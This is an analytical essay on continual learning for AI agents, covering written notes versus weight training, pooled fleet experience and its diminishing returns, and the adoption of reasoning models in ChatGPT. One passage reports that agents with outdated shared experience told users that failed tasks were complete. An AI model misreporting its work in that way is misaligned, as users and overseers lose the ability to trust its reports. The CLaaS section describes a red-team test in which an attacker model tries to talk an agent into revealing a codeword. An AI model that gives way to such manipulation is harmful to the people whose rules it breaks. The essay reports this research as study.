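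Mistral Large, a model that companies can run on their own computers, succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without notes, 10.3% with notes based on verdicts alone and 17.0% with notes based on corrections. With corrections, it solved 9 tasks in the first round and 23 in the fourth. Claude Sonnet 5 also improved, from 24.8% without notes to 39.7% with corrections, which took it from 26 tasks solved in the first round to 48 in the fourth.

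The agents forgot little of what they could already do. Of the 13 tasks Mistral solved at least once without notes, it still solved 11 when it learned from verdicts and 10 when it learned from corrections, a loss small enough to be chance. After solving a task, it solved the same task again in the next round 88% of the time when it learned from verdicts, but only 65% of the time when it learned from corrections.

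The experiment was well suited to learning from notes. Each conversation was new, so the agent could not repeat an earlier answer, but the rule that decided the outcome was the same all four times. The feedback was always correct, whereas a real customer may complain late, wrongly or not at all. Tablan and his colleagues also ran each version only once.

Towards the end of the first round, the agent's notes already held lessons from most of the other tasks, yet it did no better on tasks it was meeting for the first time than an agent without notes. The researchers think this is because each task depended on its own rule. If requests at a real bank also each depend on their own rule, the bank's agent would improve at the ones that recur and gain almost nothing on new ones.

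### Notes when the work changes

Chen and colleagues tested an agent, built on Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, that practised on 50 tasks of one kind and then 50 of another without being told when the kind changed. The tasks, arranged in four streams, included writing database queries, operating software for a user and running simulated science experiments. The researchers compared three learning methods that leave the model's weights frozen. ReasoningBank saves a note after each task and shows the agent the most similar note on the next task. GEPA rewrites general instructions that the agent reads before every task. Meta-Harness can edit the instructions, the notes and the program that runs the agent.

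| Method | Learned during practice | Lost on other kinds of task | Net gain at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| GEPA | 6.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The figures are percentage points, averaged over the four streams. The losses include temporary harm to tasks the agent had not practised yet, so the first column minus the second does not equal the third. Before any practice, the agent completed 62.0% of the test tasks on average, and the best method raised this only to 65.7%.

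The 13-point loss described above came from two kinds of request that look almost identical. In the first, the user leaves out necessary information and the agent should ask for it. In the second, the user has supplied everything and the agent should proceed. Before practice, the agent asked for missing information in about 5% of the cases where it should have. Practice with GEPA raised this to 30%, but practice on the second kind of request then led GEPA to rewrite the agent's instructions in favour of acting immediately, and the rate fell to 11%. ReasoningBank keeps its old notes, but the requests were worded so similarly that, by the end, the agent received a note from the wrong kind of task 52% of the time when information was missing.

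New instructions can also displace old ones. When the work in one stream moved from databases to operating software, GEPA condensed seven sections of database advice from 3,386 characters to 1,034, and a 4-point gain on one database disappeared. Earlier, the database advice had told the agent to explore before acting, so it looked things up when it should have asked the user. Its score on requests with missing information fell by 6.8 points before it had practised on any.

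Most offices mix their work instead of doing 50 tasks of one kind at a time. GEPA's final gain fell from 5.8 points to 0.9 when the four kinds of task were shuffled into one stream. ReasoningBank's gain hardly changed and Meta-Harness's rose slightly, but no method gained more than 2.3 points on the shuffled tasks.

### Training on single attempts

An agent at work usually gets only one try at each task. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a system that updates a model's weights using only such single attempts. It stores each attempt with its result, trains a small set of add-on weights on the stored attempts while the agent keeps working, and loads the new weights straight into the running model. Because there are few attempts, the system trains on each one many times.

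The agent, Qwen3-8B, is an open model with only 8 billion weights. It has to follow a list of rules, such as never revealing a codeword and always answering in formal English, while another model tries to talk it into breaking one. The attacker gets up to three tries in each scenario and adapts after every failure. Before training, the agent resisted every try in 27.2% of scenarios.

Fallah and colleagues put the model through 100 scenarios in five groups of 20. The best training method, a form of self-distillation in which the teacher copy sees the feedback on each attempt, gave a final score of 75.2% across all the groups. Two other methods reached 49.0% and 43.9%. For comparison, the researchers gave the model a log of past attacks and results, up to 20,000 tokens long, without changing its weights. It scored 24.1%, slightly worse than it had with no experience.

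The trained model also did better on scenarios it had not yet seen, scoring 61.2% compared with 28.3% for the model with the log, so it had learned more than the answers to particular attacks. As training continued, it lost 4.2 points on earlier groups, while the model with the log lost 8.9. This check covered only scenarios of the same kind, so it does not show whether the model became worse at unrelated tasks such as arithmetic.

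The experiment used two chips, one to run the model and one to train it. A provider that divided its chips this way would need its agents to become twice as productive to break even. The training could also fail outright. Self-distillation worked best when the system reused each attempt for up to 50 updates, but one of the other methods collapsed at that setting, a failure that customers would notice in a deployed agent.

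### The saxophone argument

Patel's saxophone argument, in which each beginner leaves only written notes for the next, implies that notes will fail where training succeeds. He thinks even an endless line of such students would not help, because the skill has to build up in a brain. He therefore doubts that AIs can do whole jobs as well as people if they can pass only text from one session to the next.

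The comparison depends on how much a new session resembles a complete beginner. A clarinet player picking up a saxophone for the first time could do a lot with a page of fingering notes. A language model has already learned a great deal about most kinds of office work in training, so in some jobs it may only need to be told how a particular office does things. In the bank experiment, for example, the model was missing a rule that could be stated in one sentence.

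Resisting a manipulative customer is more like playing an instrument, and on that task a log of past attacks did not help, while training nearly tripled the score. This is the best evidence for Patel's view among the 2026 experiments. But the log contained raw feedback that nobody had turned into lessons, and a model with 8 billion weights may make poor use of a long text. None of the four experiments tried both well-written notes and weight updates with a strong commercial model on the same tasks, so it is uncertain how much of the difference would remain in a fairer comparison.

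The bank experiment included something close to Patel's line of students. Tablan and his colleagues let each model read the notes that the other had written. On its own, Mistral never solved 49 of the tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 had solved while learning. With Sonnet's notes, Mistral succeeded in about 31% of its attempts at them. Written notes from a better student therefore often failed, but they worked far more often than they would for someone learning the saxophone.

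Notes also had only partial success in teaching a simple habit. A new receptionist needs to be told only once or twice to ask for a missing phone number, but after Chen and colleagues' agent had written itself instructions to ask for missing information, it still asked in only 30% of cases with GEPA and 61% with Meta-Harness. The saxophone argument seems about right for habits and for judgement under pressure, but too pessimistic about facts and rules. How much a provider would gain from changing weights as well as keeping notes depends on how much of a job relies on habits and judgement rather than facts and rules.

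### What providers have released

OpenAI's and Anthropic's products learn from use mainly by saving text, which OpenAI presents as memory. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), a new default model released in May draws on past chats, uploaded files and, if the user connects it, Gmail. On 4 June, according to Digital Applied (2026), OpenAI announced a larger upgrade called Dreaming, in which a background process goes through a user's conversations and keeps ChatGPT's memories up to date. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* gives the example of a photographer who mentions a camera once and later gets recommendations for equipment that fits it. In OpenAI's own tests, factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* (2026), but better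 recall doesn't necessarily mean better work. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) added that users can text their "dot", a personal assistant with the same memory as in the app. Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex also have set routines for saving memories and skills, and according to *Continual Learning Exam* the agents decide within those routines what to keep. Cursor retrains Composer every few hours, which is closer to what Fallah and colleagues did, but it gives all users the same new weights.

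### How suddenly a single agent improves

None of the four experiments shows that switching learning on made an agent better across its whole job. In the first round of the bank experiment, Mistral solved 6 tasks without notes, 5 when it learned from verdicts and 9 when it learned from corrections, but these differences were not distinguishable from chance. The agent could learn from the start but had not learned anything yet.

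Improvement could still be quick once the work began. With corrections, Mistral solved 18 tasks in the second round, twice as many as in the first. In Fallah and colleagues' experiment, each scenario took 30 to 60 seconds, so the conversations behind the rise from 27.2% to 75.2% would take less than two hours if run one after another, plus training time. If an agent handles hundreds of similar cases a day and receives a clear verdict on each, a gain like this could come within a day or two of the update, and its owner might reasonably call it sudden.

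These rates are faster than an exponent of 0.3 implies, at least for repeated work. If every kind of request at a bank came up once a month, each round of the experiment would represent a month. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 1.85 times as many tasks in the fourth round, after what would be three months of experience, as it did in the first. That improvement corresponds to an exponent of about 0.44, and Mistral's corresponds to 0.68. The gains were far smaller when the work changed. The best method in Chen and colleagues' streams completed only 6% more tasks.

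The result closest to a first-day jump came from giving a model notes that another model had already written. With Sonnet's finished notes, Mistral succeeded in 28.9% of attempts, compared with 6.4% without notes and 17.0% when it learned from its own corrections. Sonnet rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's notes. Both gains were present from the first round. But the notes came from the same 97 tasks used to test the models, and the model that wrote them had seen the correct actions whenever it failed. A provider could repeat this for a customer whose requests closely resemble those other agents have already handled. For other customers, ready-made notes might do harm, as the database advice did on requests with missing information.

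Useful work also does not rise in direct proportion to the success rate. Even in its best round, Sonnet failed just over half the tasks. A bank could not let an agent with that failure rate change customers' accounts unsupervised. Staff would have to check every case, so the bank would save much less than one would expect from the near doubling in solved tasks.

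## How the gain grows with the number of agents sharing experience

The agents in those experiments learned alone or, in one case, from the notes of one other model. A provider could pool the experience of all its agents, and forecasts of a sudden jump rely on such pooling. But a million agents do not learn a million times as much as one, because agents doing the same sort of work mostly learn the same things.

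### Common lessons and rare ones

Suppose a provider's agents do the bookkeeping for small firms. Thousands of them will notice in their first month that one bank's export file puts the date in the wrong column, but hardly any will handle a firm that moved its financial year in the middle of a merger. When several agents learn the same lesson, the pool of shared experience grows by only one lesson.

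An invented count gives an idea of how quickly overlap builds up. Say that bookkeeping involves 100 common lessons, 10,000 uncommon ones and a million rare ones. Each month, an agent has a 1 in 10 chance of meeting any particular common lesson, a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting an uncommon one and a 1 in a million chance of meeting a rare one. On average it meets ten common lessons, ten uncommon ones and one rare one. If a group contains *M* lessons and each has probability *p*, then *n* agents can expect to meet

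*M* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*)

different lessons from that group in a month.

| Agents pooling one month's work | Lessons they meet, counting repeats | Different lessons in the pool | Share of an agent's lessons next month that the pool already holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 21 | 5% |
| 100 | 2,100 | about 1,150 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 210,000 | about 20,000 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 21 million | about 642,000 | 98% |

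Going from 10,000 agents to a million makes the pool of lessons 32 times larger but hardly benefits an individual agent, because nearly all the extra lessons are ones it would encounter once in a million months. The first agent adds 21 lessons, and the millionth adds about 0.4 on average.

In December 2025, Patel argued that each of the first 1,000 consulting agents would learn a great deal and the next 1,000 would learn less. He doubted that the millionth would see anything very important that the other 999,999 had missed. He thought the gain might follow a power law in the number of deployed instances, in which case every tenfold increase in instances would multiply the gain by the same factor.

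Consulting may be more repetitive than other work. One reply to Patel is that AI research and physical jobs involve so many rare cases that even the billionth copy of a researcher would come across something important. A rare lesson in research can also be worth far more than one in bookkeeping. If one agent finds a better way to train models, every later model can use it, whereas a note about an odd merger helps only the next agent that handles one. Patel observes that robot developers currently have to visit a thousand different homes to teach robots to pick up dishes or fold laundry. He blames this on the lack of a human-like learner, but it also suggests that homes differ a lot.

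In the invented count, if missing a rare lesson does 100 times as much harm as missing any other, the pool from 10,000 agents prevents only about 17% of the harm from an agent's missing lessons, and the pool from a million agents prevents 69%. Patel and his critics could therefore agree about how much agents' lessons overlap and still disagree about how much the millionth agent adds, because they value what it finds differently.

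### What the exponent means

In the small model of output used earlier, (1 + *E*)^*b*, the exponent *b* stands for all of this. A larger fleet gathers more experience *E* in the same time. Once *E* is large, multiplying it by *m* multiplies output by about *m*^*b*. At *b* = 0.3, a thousand times as much experience gives 1,000^0.3, or about eight times the output.

| *b* | Output with 10 times the experience | Output with 1,000 times the experience | Extra experience needed to double output |
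|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 times | 2 times | 1,024 times |
| 0.3 | 2 times | 8 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32 times | 4 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 126 times | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times | 2 times |

An error in the exponent *b* can matter more than an error in the number of agents. If *b* is 0.3, overestimating the fleet tenfold makes the output forecast twice as high as it should be. If the fleet size is right but *b* is 0.5 instead of 0.3, a thousandfold increase in experience yields four times as much output as forecast.

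The exponent *b* may vary with fleet size. If output rose in line with the last column of the bookkeeping table, *b* would be about 0.5 between one agent and 100, about 0.13 between 100 and 10,000, and less than 0.01 between 10,000 and a million. In the version where missing a rare lesson does a lot of harm, it would be about 0.3 over that last range. The exponent can stay constant only while there are ever rarer lessons still worth learning, and if those run out, adding agents stops raising output.

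The exponents of 0.44 and 0.68 from the bank experiment are also a poor guide, since they describe one agent that repeated the same tasks. Agents that work at the same time cannot use each other's lessons until they pool them. This delay did no harm in a test described in *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026), where ten agents shared their successful attempts and the rules they had drawn from them. They reached a success rate of 0.62 after 50 questions each, or 500 in total, and a single agent also needed 500 questions to match them. But the ten agents worked through the same questions in different orders, so whatever one learned was useful to the rest.

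Robots shared experience less efficiently in an experiment reported in *Physical AI* (2026). One robot took about 174 minutes to reach 80% success, two took 127 minutes and four took 72. Four robots were 2.4 times as fast as one, but they used 288 minutes of robot time in total, 66% more than the single robot. Having more agents can even be a disadvantage when they have to cooperate. In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that smaller teams could outperform larger ones over the long run if the smaller teams' memory made it easier to reuse experience.

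### A claimed scaling law

Cai, Guo and colleagues (2025) claim in *FLEX* to have found a scaling law for experience. Their agent keeps its weights frozen and builds a library of written lessons, which it consults on new problems. It attempts a training problem several times, a second model explains what went wrong, and a third decides whether to add the lesson, merge it with a similar one or discard it. After practising on 49 old problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, Claude Sonnet 4's score on the 2025 competition rose from 40% to 63.3%. On a chemistry test of identifying which ingredients would make a given molecule, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 20% to 30%.

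The scaling law comes from a different test, on the GSM8K set of school arithmetic problems. Over five passes through the training problems, the agent's library grew from 1,001 lessons to 1,904, and its accuracy on those problems rose from 81.2% to 94.2%. On new problems, its accuracy rose from 81.3% to 83.3%, compared with 80.8% for the model without a library. The library grew by 576 lessons between the first and second passes but by only 64 between the fourth and fifth, as one would expect from overlap.

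These numbers cannot determine *b*. The library less than doubled in size, while a fleet might pool thousands of times more experience than one agent. The agent also gained experience by repeating the same problems, whereas a larger fleet would bring in some new ones. And the exponent depends heavily on whether one measures accuracy or improvement over the model without a library. The agent's accuracy on new problems rose with library size at an exponent of about 0.04, but its improvement rose from 0.5 points to 2.5, an exponent of 2.5. An exponent of 0.04 would mean that more experience barely helps, while 2.5 would mean that each new lesson helps more than the last.

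*Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (2026) covers a wider range of pool sizes. Its agent succeeded in 37.8% of tasks with no stored experience, and in up to 52.4% as the researchers enlarged the pool to 1,000 training tasks. The gain did not level off much within that range. The agent did best when it read three notes per task, and worse with five or ten, because some of the extra notes were irrelevant. Even if a fleet's pool held a million lessons, each agent would still have to find the few relevant to its task.

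Cai and colleagues' second claim, that agents can inherit experience, has better support. On the chemistry test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12% as an agent without a library, 18% with its own and 23% with the one Claude Sonnet 4.5 had built. Stronger models also gained from weaker models' libraries. Claude rose from 23% to 30% with Gemini's, the same gain as with its own. The test has only 100 problems, so a gap of a few points means little, but nearly all the transfers helped. *EpiCon* (2026) found that a finished bank of shared experience improved other models by an average of 3.2 points across eleven benchmarks, and other agent programs by 4.2.

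Cai and colleagues suggest mixing experience from several sources, but in their transfer tests each agent received one library at a time. These tests therefore don't show that a thousand libraries would help much more than one.

### Which agents should share

How much an agent gains from others' experience depends on what it has already seen. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* with web-browsing tasks, such as finding and clicking the right button on a travel site. They divided the tasks among 20 simulated users, each with an agent that kept its own notes. In one condition, each agent could also read lessons from the others' notes.

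Sharing experience raised the proportion of correct steps by 4.1 percentage points when the agents had no experience of the test websites, and by 1.3 points when they had seen about half of them. It made no real difference (−0.13 points) when they had seen nearly all of them. This is the overlap effect at a very small scale. Pooling would therefore help a new customer's agent, or an agent with an unusual task, more than one that has done the same job for a year.

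Sharing everything with everyone can also waste the experience. The usual test for this kind of learning is Continual Learning Bench, by Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*. It has six tasks, each a series of related problems with a hidden pattern. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database in which some prices are in cents and others in dollars, and halfway through the tables change their names. The benchmark scores learning as

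(score with experience − score without) / (highest possible score − score without).

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history of earlier problems in its context window, reached 25.4%. Systems that wrote notes or retrieved memories did worse on average, often because they kept early mistaken conclusions.

*Routed Continual Learning*, a paper from Meta (Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), tested how well that simple method works when an organisation's agents do many kinds of work. The researchers shuffled the six tasks together with 97 customer-service conversations from a bank, 398 problems in all, and ran four models on the mixture. On the same kind of scale as above, a single shared history gained an average of only 1.5% over no memory, and Claude Opus 5 did slightly worse with the history than without it.

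The researchers then added a router, a language model that assigns each new problem to a group of past problems. The agent working on the problem sees only that group's history. This raised the average gain to 22.2%. When the router could also choose how each group stored its experience, for example as full transcripts, short strategies or a statistical model, the gain reached 28.0%. This version also cost 65 to 72% less than the single history, since the agents had less irrelevant text to read.

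Part of this improvement may come from extra room, because the single history had to fit into 100,000 tokens, while each of the router's groups had 100,000 tokens of its own. The groups were also easy to tell apart, because poker hands look nothing like radio scans. In 91% of cases, the router made the same groups as a person who knew the answer. A million agents in real offices would do thousands of overlapping kinds of work, and nobody knows how well a router would sort them.

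Like the FLEX experiments, this one provides little evidence about *b*. Philip and colleagues varied how agents divided their experience but not the total amount, and the agents worked through the problems one at a time. The researchers did not test many agents updating the same group at once, or one model using a group that another had filled. To measure *b* for a fleet, a provider would have to let pools of agents of very different sizes, perhaps 100 and 100,000, learn from the same kind of work and then compare what the agents could do.

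### How providers could merge what agents learn

The simplest way to merge agents' experience is to collect written lessons in a shared library. More users help sort good lessons from bad ones. According to *SkillClaw* (2026), which updates a shared library from many users' sessions, a single user seldom provides enough evidence to tell a general improvement from a quirk. *FederatedSkill* (2026) avoids some of the privacy problem by having each user's agent upload only its edits to the library, not the transcripts. It also warns that merging everyone's lessons carelessly produces a general library that suits no particular user.

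Agents often do worse with a larger library. Hu and colleagues scored how well agents followed users' coding rules. In one of their three test sets, agents scored 62.7 out of 100 with a library that kept every new lesson and grew to 462 entries. They scored 69.3 with a library of 40 entries that was maintained by combining and deleting lessons. When agents could also see other users' preferences, some applied the wrong person's, despite labels and instructions not to. In *CoMem* (2026), teams of agents with a conventional shared memory frequently did worse than teams with none. On one benchmark, a team scored 67.8 without memory and 59.5 with it. The paper attributes this partly to agents with different roles overwriting each other's strategies until they all behaved alike.

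Shared lessons can also go out of date for the whole fleet at once. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents on services with incomplete documentation. The agents succeeded in 63% of tasks without experience and in all of them with valid experience. After the services changed, agents with the old experience succeeded in 23%, and told users that the failed tasks were done. If a popular payroll service changed one field in its forms, an outdated shared note could lead thousands of agents to make the same mistake on the same day.

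A provider can instead merge weight changes. Suppose several copies of a model have each had further training on a different subject. The provider works out how each copy's weights differ from the original, averages the differences and adds the average to the original. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, made 10,866 merged models this way and with three related methods, from one to nine specialists at a time. Average prediction error followed

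error = floor + *A* / (*k* + *c*),

where *k* is the number of specialists, *A* depends on the size of the model and *c* is a small constant. If *c* is zero, five specialists remove 80% of the error above the floor that one specialist leaves, and nine remove 89%. Most of the gain had arrived by the fifth or sixth.

This is a much stricter limit than a power law with *b* = 0.3, because error cannot fall below the floor however many specialists the provider adds, and the thousandth changes almost nothing. Nobody has tested the formula beyond nine specialists, and prediction error is not the same as useful output. Still, there is reason to expect averaging to lose the rare lessons that the long-tail argument depends on. In an equal average of 1,000 agents' changes, each agent's change counts for a thousandth, so a lesson that most of them learned survives, but one that a single agent learned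 nearly vanishes.

Averaging can also damage skills that the specialists have. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) calls this a see-saw effect, because improving one subject can make another worse. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) adds that merging works well when the models have stayed similar but is less reliable for large language models.

Several developers now combine specialists by distillation instead. A student model attempts each task and learns from a teacher's predictions, as in self-distillation, but the teacher is the specialist for that subject. KAT-Coder-V2.5 combines five specialists this way, and Solar Open 2 combines twelve, including ones for mathematics, coding and safety (*Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, 2026). Each practice task goes to only one specialist, so adding specialists does not by itself increase the total computing they use. This resembles Millidge's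 picture of agents bringing their lessons back to a central model, except that these specialists learned in training rather than at customers' offices.

Distillation also loses some skill. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) trained a small student model from larger specialist models on a set of agent tasks. Ordinary training on the specialists' answers gave the student 99.3% of their skill in their own subjects but lowered its scores on other subjects by 14.8 points. Training the student on its own attempts lowered those scores by only 3.3 points, but it gained just 73.3% of the specialists' skill. When the specialists were the same size as the student, both methods recovered about 95% or more. A provider that merged its agents' lessons every week would face this trade-off each time.

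Twelve specialists are also far fewer than a million agents. A provider would probably group the agents by kind of work, train one specialist per group and distil the specialists into the next model.

### Several fleets learning separately

Competing providers do not pool experience with each other, and Nadella's observation that programmers use several models suggests that the world's agents will stay divided among a few fleets. If three providers each have a third of the experience, each has about 28% less output at *b* = 0.3 than one provider would have with all of it. The loss is 10% at *b* = 0.1 and 54% at *b* = 0.7. Customers who refuse to share also reduce the pool. If only a tenth of a fleet's work can be pooled, output halves at *b* = 0.3.

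Competition would slow learning a little in routine office work and possibly a lot in research. In the bookkeeping example, a fleet with a third of the million agents would have learned 97% of the lessons an agent meets in its next month, compared with 98% for a single fleet of all the agents. With costly rare lessons, the figures are 40% and 69%.

A firm that uses several AI providers could pool some of the experience that competition keeps separate. Written lessons help models from different companies, so the firm could keep its own library of them for all its agents to read. It could not share weight changes this way, because they work only in the model that produced them.

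## How quickly reasoning models changed use among existing users

Agents can pool only the experience they gather with continual learning switched on, so the gain also depends on how quickly customers start using it. The closest precedent is the spread of reasoning models, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT when hundreds of millions of people already used it. For almost a year, users had to select these models themselves, and few did. In August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing automatically when to use them, and within three days daily use among free users had risen at least sevenfold. Four months later, OpenAI removed automatic selection for free users.

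### What reasoning models do

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. If someone asks which of three mortgages costs least over ten years, an ordinary chat model starts its reply immediately and may pick the one with the lowest monthly payment. A reasoning model first adds up the payments for each mortgage, and may notice that it left out a fee and correct the sum before replying. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a shift from answering in a single pass to deliberating in several steps.

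A reasoning model's working costs money because the provider generates it token by token, just like the reply. If a reply takes 300 tokens and the working another 3,000, the provider generates 11 times as much text. At 100 tokens a second, the user waits 33 seconds instead of 3. When the provider's chips are busy, the extra tokens also leave less capacity for other users.

### Eleven months as an option

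OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, to paying ChatGPT users in September 2024 and at first limited them to 30 messages a week. A subscriber who sent 20 messages a day could use it for about a fifth of those messages. The full version, o1, followed on 5 December. Aubakirova and colleagues call it the first widely adopted reasoning model.

Free access to reasoning models came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which anyone could download or use in the company's app. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI released o3-mini, which free ChatGPT users could try by pressing a button. In April, paying users got two stronger models, o3 and o4-mini, which could search the web, run code and study images while they reasoned. According to OpenAI's ChatGPT release notes, they typically answered in under a minute.

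By August 2025, subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month plan, had been able to use reasoning models for nearly 11 months and free users for six. Yet on a given day only 7% of Plus subscribers and fewer than 1% of free users did so, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Willison (2025), a blogger who covers AI tools, remarked on how few people had used the model menu to switch to a better model than GPT-4o, the default. To choose well from the menu that summer, a Plus subscriber had to know that o3 was better at hard problems than GPT-4.1, which the names did not suggest.

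### Three days in August 2025

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI began replacing that menu with GPT-5, the new default for all logged-in users. Fortune (2025) describes GPT-5 in ChatGPT as a system of several models behind a router, a program that switches to deeper reasoning when a question needs it. William Falcon, head of Lightning AI, told Fortune that developers had combined models in similar ways since about 2018.

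OpenAI kept training the router on users' behaviour, such as when they switched to another model. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, thought the router was meant to save money by sending some questions to smaller models and to give many people their first experience of reasoning.

On 10 August, three days after the launch, Altman posted that the share of users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7% on the free plan and from 7% to 24% on Plus (Dataconomy, 2025). OpenAI had more than 700 million weekly users at about that time, so the rise probably meant that at least several million more people were using reasoning models each day.

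The default explains most of the jump among free users, who could already have turned on reasoning with a button but mostly hadn't. The Plus figure is harder to interpret, because subscribers could still pick the reasoning version of GPT-5 by hand and Altman did not say how many had. Many people were also trying out a heavily advertised new model. Others had lost the model they normally used, because OpenAI removed several older ones at the launch. After complaints, it restored GPT-4o for paying users on 12 August.

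Altman's figures describe use on a single day, but two accounts treat them as the share of free users who had ever tried a reasoning model, which makes the earlier reluctance look greater than it was. Fast Company (2025) wrote that just 1% of nonpaying users had queried a reasoning model before GPT-5, and SemiAnalysis wrote that over 99% of free users had yet to interact with one. If a different 0.5% of free users had tried reasoning each day, half of all free users would have tried it within 100 days. The same people probably came back often, so the true share is lower than half but could be well above 1%.

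Altman's figures also measure the share of users, not the share of work. If everyone sends the same number of messages, and the 7% of free users who use reasoning do so for one message in five, reasoning handles only 1.4% of messages. If those answers are 11 times as long as the others, they make up about 14% of the generated text. The same behaviour therefore gives 7%, 1.4% or 14%, depending on whether one counts users, messages or tokens. The rollout share is closest to the share of messages.

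OpenAI set the Plus limit at 3,000 reasoning messages a week on 12 August to accommodate the extra use. That was a hundred times the first limit for o1-preview. Altman expected reasoning use to keep growing and said OpenAI would have to make trade-offs, for instance between ChatGPT and the API, or between existing and new users.

### Why OpenAI reversed the change

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped switching automatically to reasoning for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. From then on, they got GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast model, unless they selected reasoning from a menu. OpenAI wrote that it made the change "to maximize choice".

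Journalists gave other reasons for the change. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* treats it as a way to save money. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which relays reporting by WIRED, adds that reasoning answers were slow and that, according to one unnamed source, the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users. OpenAI cited user feedback. The Decoder's article argues that OpenAI should have taught people that a slower answer is often better.

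The claim about daily users relies on one person's account, but OpenAI's other decisions support the explanation about speed. In September 2025, after complaints about slow answers, it let paying users choose how long GPT-5 should think and made a shorter time the default. In January 2026 it cut the default thinking time because it had seen that users preferred faster responses, and in February it cut it slightly again. In September 2026 it ended automatic switching for Plus and Pro subscribers too, except when ChatGPT switches for safety reasons.

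The cost of serving answers probably mattered as well, especially for free users. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (August 2026) announced unlimited text chats for these users and a Think button for harder questions. Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) notes that free users get GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model of its family. OpenAI can afford unlimited chats much more easily when most answers are short and come from a small model.

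However, free users kept some of the benefit. Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI has built light reasoning into its fast model for tougher questions. In August 2026 it started using a single model for both quick and slow answers on the Plus and Pro plans, with a slider to set how much it thinks. GPT-6, which reached ChatGPT that October, can start answering while it is still thinking, so people spend less time waiting. The fast default model has also improved. In OpenAI's own tests on financial, medical and legal questions, Luna gave answers with at least one factual error about 62% less often than the earlier GPT-5.5 Instant.

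OpenAI thus made a form of reasoning that uses little compute part of the default and left the more compute-intensive form to people who ask for it. A provider of learning agents might similarly give agents notes by default and train separate weights only for users who request them.

### What the token counts add

Software developers took up reasoning models much faster than ChatGPT users did. Aubakirova and colleagues studied more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter. According to *OpenRouter's State of AI*, XAGI Labs' summary of the study, the share of tokens going to reasoning models rose from zero to over 50%, mostly in the year after o1's release.

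Reasoning models can account for more than half of the tokens while handling less than half of the requests, if they use more tokens per request. If a request to a reasoning model used twice as many tokens as an ordinary one, half of the tokens would come from a third of the requests. If it used ten times as many, half would come from one request in eleven. The true ratio is probably nearer to two than to ten, because OpenRouter's counts include the text that models read as well as the text they write.

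Much of the traffic was also new. In a post that accompanied the study, Aubakirova and Midha (2025) reported that OpenRouter's traffic grew roughly tenfold, from about 10 trillion tokens a year to more than 100 trillion. If the original customers had kept sending the same amount, they would account for at most a tenth of the later total. New customers have no old habits to change, so the study provides little evidence of how fast existing users switched.

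Developers can also switch to reasoning models more easily than ChatGPT users can. Once a developer sets a program to use a reasoning model, every later request goes to that model, while a ChatGPT user has to decide again whenever a hard question comes up. Agents are like developers' programs in this way, since whoever sets up an agent can turn on a feature once for all its work.

OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that reasoning tokens per organisation on its API grew 320-fold in a year, while the volume of ChatGPT messages grew eightfold. LeadDev, a publication for software engineering managers, dates this growth from November 2024. OpenAI had released o1-preview only two months earlier, so the starting point was very low. A 320-fold rise would take an organisation from three reasoning answers a day to about a thousand, which a single customer-service program could produce.

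OpenAI did not publish the starting amounts, a central complaint in Heise's *OpenAI publishes a vague report on the state of AI in companies*. Dividing 320 by 8 does not show how much more each person relied on reasoning, because the 320 describes software that calls the API and the 8 describes messages in ChatGPT.

Counting people gives a better idea of how far reasoning had spread in companies. More than a year after o1-preview came out, 86% of active users of OpenAI's plan for large companies had used reasoning at least once. That figure includes people who tried it only once, and it doesn't show how much of their work people used it for.

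### Availability, defaults and new kinds of work

OpenAI made reasoning available fairly quickly. Free users got a reasoning model about four and a half months after paying users got o1-preview, and later releases reached them sooner. GPT-5 started rolling out to free and paying individuals on the same day, and large organisations followed. The GPT-6 models for everyday chat reached paying users on 7 October 2026, and OpenAI scheduled their release to free users for the next day. It was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, which it first gave to a limited set of organisations in September 2026.

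OpenAI took longer to turn reasoning on by default, doing so nearly 11 months after o1-preview. Use rose within days, but OpenAI kept that default for only four months on the free plan and 13 months on Plus. A provider can quickly turn an ability on for everyone, but it will leave it on only if people like the result and the provider can afford it.

People take longest to start giving a new model different kinds of work. An accountant who uses ChatGPT to reword her emails, for example, gains little from automatic reasoning until she thinks to ask for a check of a tax calculation, which a software update can't make her do. Neither Altman's figures nor the token counts separate such new tasks from old ones.

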